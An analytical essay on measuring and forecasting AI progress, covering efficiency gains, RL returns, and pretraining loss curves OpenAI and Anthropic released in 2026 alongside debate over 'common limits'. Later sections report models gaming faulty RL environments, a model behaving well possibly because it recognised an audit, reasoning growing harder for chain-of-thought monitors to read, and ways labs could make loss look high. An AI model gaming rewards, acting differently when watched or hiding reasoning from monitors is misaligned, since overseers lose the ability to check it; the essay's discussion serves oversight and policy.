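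Patel and Han avoided the problem by training combinations of public model recipes and datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which specify details such as the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered scrape of the whole web. They trained models at several compute budgets, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They also repeated runs to reduce noise.

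The 12-fold gain from newer data and the 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes, both measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, were largely independent, since adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying them gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Ho's estimate works out at about 2.8-fold a year, though for a different period and measure of performance.

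For several reasons, the split may not hold for frontier models, which use millions of times more compute. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design makes large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting the model into memory. These problems hardly arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the experiment captures little of the value of solving them. Large models also have more capacity than small ones to absorb bad text, and a developer who filters strictly may have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which hurts performance. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which the benefit of filtering fell as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

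Other evidence also suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite *DataComp-LM* (2024), which found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. However, the paper's own new dataset was about ten times better.

The experiment has a bias in the opposite direction, because it can't show the value of having more text, which matters a great deal to a lab that needs trillions of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 dataset contains. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, which the labs use widely.

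A lab could answer much of this by training a model on each of the 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets. At 10²³ FLOP per model, this would take about 5% of the compute of a single 10²⁶ FLOP run.

### Methods whose gain grows with compute

Small experiments mislead most when a method's advantage depends on scale. Suppose an old method has the loss L = E + pC^(−a) and a new one has L = E + qC^(−b), where C is training compute and E is again the irreducible loss. The efficiency gain is the compute that the old method would need to match the new one, divided by the compute that the new one used. With these formulas,

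gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is 1.4 times a, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences between transformers and LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer. They trained versions of each with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, which implies a ratio of exponents close to the 1.4 in the example. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

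The team also built a "retro" transformer without several improvements made after 2017. It needed more compute than the modern one by about the same factor at every scale. Most of the smaller improvements each gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Their effects overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the individual gains.

The benefit of DeepMind's correction to the 2020 scaling law, known as the Chinchilla rule, also grows with scale, because the old rule wasted little compute on small runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the Chinchilla rule improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer and 2.6 to improvements that do not depend on scale. Multiplied together, the three factors give a total of about 3,400,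 within a factor of 6.5 of Ho's estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 20.

This reconstruction relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had about a ten-thousandth as many parameters as Gopher. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team also assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs. Forethought cites one paper that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grew with compute. The papers disagree widely about its size, but if either is right, scale accounts for even more of past progress.

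Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM. With Gundlach's constant factor of 2, the same series would show no growth when compared with an ordinary transformer. A lab could truthfully report either number, and a forecaster who did not know the baseline would draw the wrong conclusion from at least one of them.

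### Whether automated research would accelerate itself

These measurements affect forecasts of what researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If AI systems take over AI research, they might develop better methods, use them to build better AI researchers, and repeat the cycle without any new chips. This would be hard to govern, because a regulator watching chip purchases and data centres might see nothing unusual.

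Davidson describes a quantity on which many models of the process depend:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The ratio r is past growth in efficiency divided by growth in research inputs, which include researchers and computing power. If r is above 1, each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress peters out. Any error in measuring past efficiency growth carries over into r.

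Scale-dependent methods cause such an error. When a lab discovers a method and then trains with more compute, some of the measured gain comes from the extra compute. An explosion would happen with roughly fixed compute, so it would not get that boost. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The last row below follows from those numbers.

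| Illustrative figures | Usual measurement | Compute held at 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Annual growth rate (natural logarithm of the gain) | 1.20 | 0.92 |

Holding compute fixed lowers both the growth rate and r by about a quarter. An r estimate of 2 would become 1.5, still above the threshold, but an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, changing the forecast from an explosion to a fizzle.

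Davidson expects the real correction to be small because he guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and their training compute does not grow much in that time. He also guesses that rumours of tenfold annual gains come from the usual measurement.

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. His two calculations require a scaling curve for a company's older methods, the performance of its newest model, and the performance of the newer methods trained with the older amount of compute. Estimating r also requires the growth in the company's research inputs. Outsiders would need to know how often the company makes the comparison and which older methods it uses as the baseline. The full scaling curve would help competitors judge the company's efficiency, so a company worried about that could publish only the two gains, here 3.3 and 2.5, which would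 be enough to correct an estimate of r.

People could disagree about future progress even with good data on past progress. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team argues that the biggest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which makes an explosion on fixed compute less likely. Forethought accepts that this dependence on scale lowers estimates of past progress at fixed compute, but notes that it also makes the past a worse guide to the future. Each new level of compute may allow methods that did not work before, and an explosion that began with very large clusters could yield many of them.

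The same uncertainty affects proposals to cap training runs. Forethought discusses one that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap could in five years match a present-day run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If much of the past improvement came from scale, the cap would limit abilities for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research as well.

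### Reinforcement learning from a handful of charts

Outsiders have even less information about reinforcement learning (RL). In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to estimate its returns from charts that labs had shown at product launches. OpenAI's announcement of o1 plotted the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, in two panels. One showed the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, the computing power used to answer questions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from both compute axes, but they were logarithmic and each covered a factor of about 100.

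A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for RL was about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase. This is roughly consistent with a chart from the launch of o3, in which scores rose from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000.

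Ord then combined this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute, the usual increase between GPT generations. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, matching one generation's gain would take a million times more RL compute.

Labs had still gained a lot from RL, because they started by using so little compute on it. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch suggested that the company had reached that point. Ord concluded that labs had nearly run out of RL gains that required little extra compute, and that most further gains from compute would have to come from letting models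 think for longer.

Several people who replied disputed Ord's premise that pretraining had also stalled. One noted that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a software engineering test, and argued that OpenAI had moved to RL because it offered more improvement per additional dollar. Ord answered that the overall improvement still looked smaller than earlier ones, and that loss could keep falling on schedule without making models much more useful. OpenAI's later loss figures show that pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, which counts against Ord's forecast that thinking time was the only form of compute scaling left, but they do not test the estimate for RL.

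That estimate has a weakness of its own, which an open study published in the same month makes clear. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing ways of doing RL. They fitted the success rate R on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is RL compute, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run and predicted the second half well.

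Ord's readings fit a curve of this kind. If scores can range from 0% to 100%, B is about 0.3 for both RL charts and 0.6 for inference. But Khatri's team found that RL recipes differ in their ceilings as well as their efficiency, and that a recipe that scores higher early on can end up lower. A lab that finds a better recipe moves to a different curve, so the slope of one chart is little help in predicting the next model's scores. Outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's charts whether it had trained o3 with o1's recipe.

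Khatri's results do not include figures for frontier models, and the longest run used under 2% of the chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 4. Forethought cites evidence that RL on small models plateaus well below what larger models achieve, but it found no study measuring how RL's efficiency gain changes with compute. The labs have run that experiment at full scale, and the axis labels that OpenAI removed would have helped outsiders begin to estimate the relationship.

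### Predicting abilities from other abilities

Some forecasters try to do without compute figures. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a standard statistical method to reduce benchmark scores for about 100 public models to a few underlying measures. Three of these account for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within a family of models that share a design and data, the measures rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others.

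The team then fitted S-shaped curves to predict performance on harder tasks from the underlying measures. Curves fitted only to data from weaker models predicted fairly accurately how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks. Forecasters can place a secretive lab's model on such a curve from its test scores, without knowing how the lab trained it. To predict when models will reach a given point on the curve, forecasters also have to project the trend in the underlying measures over time, and that trend may change.

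In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used this two-step approach to forecast scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They expected the best specialised agents to reach 87% and models running in a simple agent program to reach 54%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the best results at the time, and models running in a simple agent program had passed 70%. The first forecast was therefore a little high and the second much too low. The researchers had warned that their method did not account for the growing use of inference compute.

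### The speed-up of 2024

Trend forecasts would have missed the acceleration that came with reasoning models, as a rough check against Epoch AI's published scores shows. The best model in March 2022, GPT-3.5, scored 118.6 on Epoch's capability index, and the best in May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.3. A straight line through the two rises by about 6 points a year and reaches about 140 in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month, more than a year and a half before the line reaches that score in early 2027.

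Nobody made this forecast at the time, because Epoch didn't launch the index until 2025. METR likewise first published its trend in task length in March 2025, about five months after the trend accelerated, by Epoch's later estimate.

People who relied on judgement also expected slower progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave a median date of 2035 for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI specialists gave 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because the forecasts were made in 2022, they do not show how many forecasters would have changed their minds by mid-2024, when there were some hints of faster progress. In July 2024, two months before the release of o1, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry,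 but the report contained no curve that a forecaster could extend.

Forecasters could measure the acceleration once it had happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. The analysts started with the early data, tested each curve on later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the capability index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit overall used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line rising about two to three times as fast.

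A forecaster could not have drawn the line for reasoning models until several of them existed. Epoch also chose its candidate curves after the acceleration, so the test favours curves that bend upwards. Several other curves did almost as well, including some that would give very different forecasts a few years ahead. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Labs have concentrated RL on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

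The industry's best score can also hide differences between labs. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist later argued that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Epoch's scores support the first of these claims. OpenAI's best score rose by about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 until just before o1-preview, then by more than 13 a year until December 2025. Anthropic's rose by about 11 a year from July 2023 to June 2024 and by 14 a year over the next 17 months, though the early models' scores are uncertain by several points.

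*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic might simply have scaled up RL a year after OpenAI. A late switch to RL would be a single step, whereas AI that speeds up research could keep doing so. Benchmark scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but Anthropic's records of how much compute it put into RL, and when, would be a good test.

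### Workplace tasks and unreleased models

Even an accurate benchmark forecast may overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from capability scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from converting an index score into a task length, and some from the difference between tidy test problems and ordinary work. Forecasters who want to predict when AI will transform research need the internal figures as well as the benchmark trend.

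Unreleased models produce an error in the opposite direction, because a public trend includes an ability only once outsiders can test it, which may be months after the lab first had it. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a lab that holds back a model for three months has a hidden lead of 3.5 points, about the gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A constant delay between training and release shifts the trend without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes progress look slower. If labs lengthened the delay from three months to six over a year, the public would see nine months of progress in twelve, and a true rate of 14 points a year would look like 10.5. Outsiders would conclude that progress was slowing while the labs moved further ahead of what anyone else could test. Companies could correct much of this error by releasing each model with the date they finished training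 it.

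## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

On 22 November and 4 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their main models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, along with figures for models they had not released. Both companies withheld the compute, the data and the fitted formulas.

### OpenAI's figures and the proposal for common limits

Pachocki's post gave the log-perplexity of 13 released models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one internal model. OpenAI had tested them all on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7), Astra 0.761 and the internal model 0.732 (a perplexity of about 2.1). The range is probably narrow because much of any program is easy to predict. Every model in the series can close a bracket or repeat a variable's name, so the differences come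 from tokens that require some understanding of what the program does.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the data even though it helped competitors, because he judged the industry's need for shared safety measures more urgent.

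Pachocki had in mind a set of "common limits". Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One possible milestone was developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A perplexity limit would set a minimum loss. Pachocki did not propose a number, but expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be.

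The Chinese technology site 机器之心 summarises the case for loss as a measure of AI progress in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss puts a broad range of abilities into one number, and it does not run into a maximum score as benchmarks do. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A lab can also measure it before RL, the stage that may make a model dangerous. Pachocki's best evidence was that OpenAI's models had recently started to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

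### METR's estimate and its range

METR published an analysis two days later. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham calculated their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the released models, with a slope of 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year after. They left the internal model out of the fit.

The factor of seven is approximate. METR's own range is about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steep line covers only nine months, and a single step accounts for most of the fall in the shallow line, which covers almost four years. That step is the 0.08 drop in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out a year apart by the release dates in Epoch AI's index. Loss then barely changed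 until GPT-5.2 in December 2025, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5.

An analyst who started the series at GPT-4 would therefore find a slower early trend and a larger acceleration. But the pace of 2026 is only about twice that of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI had improved its base models quickly once before, so the long flat stretch needs explaining as much as the steep fall.

### Catching up or speeding up

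gw's explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then recovered, covers both. gw calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR made a mistake in leaving it out of the report.

gw's argument is mainly about timing. The break in METR's chart falls close to the arrival of Spud, OpenAI's base model of about March 2026. gw puts five or six months between Spud and the base model behind Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply two years of ordinary research, and begin using chips that its earlier pretraining had left idle. It may have overlapped several runs of increasing size.

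The dates are consistent with this account but do not prove it, because research could also have sped up in the same months. From GPT-4 to Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.149 in 44 months, or about 0.041 a year. If that is OpenAI's normal pace and the faster decline in 2026 came from a backlog, the decline should slow to roughly that rate once the backlog is gone. If research has become faster, the recent pace could last. The table starts from the internal model's loss of 0.732 in November 2026.

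| | Recent pace continues | Return to the long-run pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss per year | 0.156 | 0.041 |
| Time to reach 0.70 | 2.5 months | 9 months |
| Time to reach 0.68 | 4 months | 15 months |
| Loss in November 2027 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The difference affects how much time labs would have under Pachocki's proposal to agree on a limit before OpenAI reached the window where he expects new abilities. They would have until about February 2027 on the first path and until late summer on the second.

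OpenAI's own expectations do not fit either straight line very well. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) includes the claim that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. That describes progress in bursts separated by slower periods. It is closer to gw's picture of 2026 than to a permanent change of pace, though Pachocki evidently thinks the next burst could come soon.

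Deliberate pauses will make the test harder to interpret. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Dario Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If loss falls more slowly in 2027, the cause might be such pauses rather than a backlog that has run out, and outsiders will need the dates of the pauses to tell the difference.

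### Toby Ord's doubt about the measurement

Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's chart was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

A small sample alone would not produce such a curve. All the models were tested on the same code, so an unusually hard sample would be hard for all of them, and most of the error cancels when the models are compared. To produce the curve, an artefact would have to favour the 2026 models in particular. The tokenizer change can't do this, because OpenAI made it in 2024.

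The age of the code could explain the sudden fall in loss. If the sample includes recent programs, a newer model's training data will cover software libraries that an older model's did not. But this advantage should grow gradually as each new model trains on later text. It would cause a sudden fall only if OpenAI had kept the same old text for years and then replaced it all at once. Something similar may have happened, since the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that OpenAI reused a base model, or changed it very little, for about a year. Even so, the effect would have to be large to account for a fall of more than 0.1.

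OpenAI could resolve the question with little effort by testing the same 14 models on a second held-out sample, such as prose or code of known age. Until it does, the direction of the curve seems fairly reliable, but its exact steepness seems less certain.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December and said he was "responding in kind". He gave both losses and scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. The table shows some of the figures that 机器之心 reported. The site dates the release of Fable 5.2 to September 2026, but Anthropic announced the model in November.

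| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
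| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss curve gives some evidence about what happened at OpenAI. If AI tools had sped up research everywhere, Anthropic's loss should also have started to fall faster in 2026. METR's updated post says it seems to have done so, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

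A rough calculation supports this. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and then about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. Without the internal models, the rate from April to Fable 5.2 is 0.031 a year assuming a September release, or 0.022 assuming a November one, so much or nearly all of the acceleration disappears. The calculation uses no model between February 2025 and April 2026, so it would miss a change of pace that began in late 2025.

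Anthropic's figures therefore suggest that research acceleration alone does not explain the sevenfold change at OpenAI. A general speed-up of perhaps a factor of two, combined with OpenAI's recovery from a stall, would fit both curves. This reading is tentative because it relies on a few months of data and on unreleased models that nobody outside Anthropic has tested.

The late arrival of large-scale RL may fully explain the jump in Anthropic's capability scores in late 2025, as nostalgebraist suggested. But RL hardly affects pretraining loss, so it can't explain the fall in loss on the published curves. Something in Anthropic's pretraining must have improved as well.

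### Why 0.237 and 0.761 are on different scales

Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of Astra's, but this does not mean that Anthropic has the better base model, because loss is an average per token and the two companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.80, for a total of 200. If another model has the same total loss but its tokenizer splits the passage into 320 tokens, its average loss is 0.625.

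On the day of Pachocki's post, Davidmanheim objected (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) that a single limit on loss per token would make Anthropic appear closer to the limit than OpenAI, because Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word. Three OpenAI employees replied that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment would not be hard. They are right about the arithmetic, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

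But it would not make the published numbers comparable. Anthropic's tokenizer would have to produce more than three times as many tokens as OpenAI's from the same code to explain the whole gap. Most of the difference probably comes from the test samples, because each lab used its own codebase, and one may contain far more repetitive or conventional code than the other.

Comparing percentage changes is not much safer. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out in March 2023. By November 2026, OpenAI's best released model had a loss 16% lower than GPT-4's, and Anthropic's had a loss 24% lower than Claude 1's. The effect of the tokenizers would cancel in these percentages if neither company had changed its tokenizer, but OpenAI did. The irreducible part of the loss, which no model can remove, may also be a larger share of the total in one sample than in the other.

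A fair comparison of the two companies' losses requires a common text. Developers may train on a public sample, by accident or on purpose. If the sample is secret, someone both companies trust has to hold it and run their unreleased base models on it. Mowshowitz is content to start without a common text, because the trend within each company's own models matters most at first. That trend is enough for a forecaster who wants to know whether progress is speeding up, but a limit meant to bind competitors equally requires a common text.

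### A lower loss and a weaker model

Kaplan objects to limits on loss mainly because they would miss the gains from RL. His example uses four OpenAI models. The last column shows Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

A limit that barred any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. It also scores higher on Epoch's version, where the two models' uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points above 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss. Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

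A defender of loss as a measure could answer that comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 is unfair, because OpenAI had given o3 a lot of RL and GPT-4.5 none of the kind that makes a reasoning model. Loss describes the pretrained model that RL starts from. A limit that stopped GPT-4.5 would also have stopped any reasoning model OpenAI could have built on it, which might have been stronger than o3.

This answer covers GPT-4.5 but not o3. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while its loss fell by 0.002, and no limit on loss could have prevented that gain. But Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements", which could include a capability score. If so, the two companies disagree more about which measure should make a lab stop than about what to measure.

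METR ran into the same loose connection from the other side. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break in trend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Kaplan's figures make the mismatch plain. OpenAI's score rose at a rate of about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, when its loss was flat. From o3 to Astra the loss fell by 0.141, yet the score rose by only about 17 points a year. (The later figure may be a little low, since Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations.)

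On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens in a row, as when they reason at length before answering. Benchmarks measure both skills, but a loss test measures only the first, because the model has to predict each token of a fixed text without reasoning beforehand. OpenAI's models improved in the two skills at different times, so the capability index could rise steadily even though the loss did not fall steadily.

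METR presented this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. The hypothesis fits the history of reasoning models well, but testing it would require measuring the second skill separately. If it is correct, a forecaster would be badly wrong to expect abilities to arrive seven times faster because loss was falling seven times faster.

### Gaming a limit

A developer facing a limit would want its loss to look high, and Kaplan lists several ways to achieve this without weakening the finished model. A lab could lower the learning rate less than usual at the end of pretraining and make up the difference in later training. It could train the model partly on some goal other than predicting the next token, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once and the usual loss is no longer the natural measure. It could also leave the test code in a format the model had rarely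 seen.

This could happen without anyone intending to cheat. Neither customers nor the lab's own staff choose a model for its pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the company almost no harm, and many small technical choices could gradually push the figure that way. Kaplan argues that a lab can lower a capability score only by making its product worse or lying about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

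Kaplan's argument is stronger for products than for internal models, which a limit would have to stop first. No customer sees an internal model's score, so a lab could test the model with little computing time or a clumsy agent program and report the low result honestly. For Kaplan's own chart, Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in publicly available ones, which shows how much discretion a lab has. Both measures therefore need an outsider who can see how the lab ran the test.

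Commenters on the forum LessWrong also disagreed. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought it would surely be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a lab cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives. It may be harder to manipulate than benchmarks, which labs already tend to train towards. But labs are usually tempted to inflate scores, so their record on benchmarks is weak evidence of how they would behave if they wanted a low score.

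### Whether a limit would push labs towards RL

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models more dangerous. Labs would train smaller, cheaper base models and give them much more RL. They might even move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, where it would not count toward the cap. Anthropic's RL uses thousands of environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training amplifies the mistake, and the model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what the developer intended. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

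Anthropic supported this with results from an automated audit of four models that had gone through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend is in the direction Kaplan expects, but he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most often aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The comparison suggests that a stronger base model comes out of the same process better aligned, but it does not test the other half of the claim, that extra RL makes a weak base model worse. To test that, Anthropic would have to train one base model with different amounts of RL and audit each version.

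OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. A better base model can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads the reasoning. Kaplan concedes much of this. OpenAI has found that the range of tasks a model can do without written reasoning grows as loss falls, and has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked.

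Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. Stronger monitors can spot suspicious actions that weaker ones would miss, but they help much less with reasoning that never appears in text. On balance, Kaplan thinks capping pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted is the greater risk. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two risks, and such an experiment would help the debate more than another year of loss figures.

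Stein-Perlman rejects both kinds of limit on model ability because labs would keep discovering better methods while they respected the limit, and anyone who later ignored it or stole the methods could use them all at once. He would instead restrict computing power or make labs wait before using a new model.

Anthropic instead proposes that labs keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work humans still direct. Evaluators placed inside the labs would test unreleased models, and a lab would wait some days before letting a new model work on AI research. A limit on capability scores would not obviously favour Anthropic, whose strongest internal model scores 186.3, against 176.4 for Astra. Anthropic would reach the limit first unless OpenAI's internal model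 is much stronger than Astra.

Pachocki continued to argue for a ceiling, telling MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December, "We must establish a stopping point." The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI's perplexity post nor its later essay on human control named an outside verifier. Without one, the company that might have to stop would also choose the code, run the test and report the result.

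### How far ahead the unreleased models were

Data on the internal models gave forecasters their first systematic evidence of the gap between the models labs have and the ones they sell. Kaplan confirmed that the internal model with the lowest loss was the strongest Anthropic was using internally. It scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale.

At the industry's recent pace of 14 points a year, the internal lead of 6.9 points is about six months of progress. But Anthropic was improving faster than that, as its released models gained 9.5 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. If that gain took three months, the internal lead is a little over two months at the same rate. If it took five months, the lead is between three and four. The internal model had already scored 181.8 in September, so a forecaster who tested every Claude model available in early December would still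 have rated Anthropic below the level it had reached in September.

OpenAI's internal model has a loss 0.029 below Astra's. That gap equals about two months of progress at METR's steep rate, or more than eight months at the slower rate of 0.041 a year. The internal model's capability score is unknown, even to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed enough to show that a lead existed, but only Anthropic's figures allow a forecaster to estimate what the lead might mean for performance.

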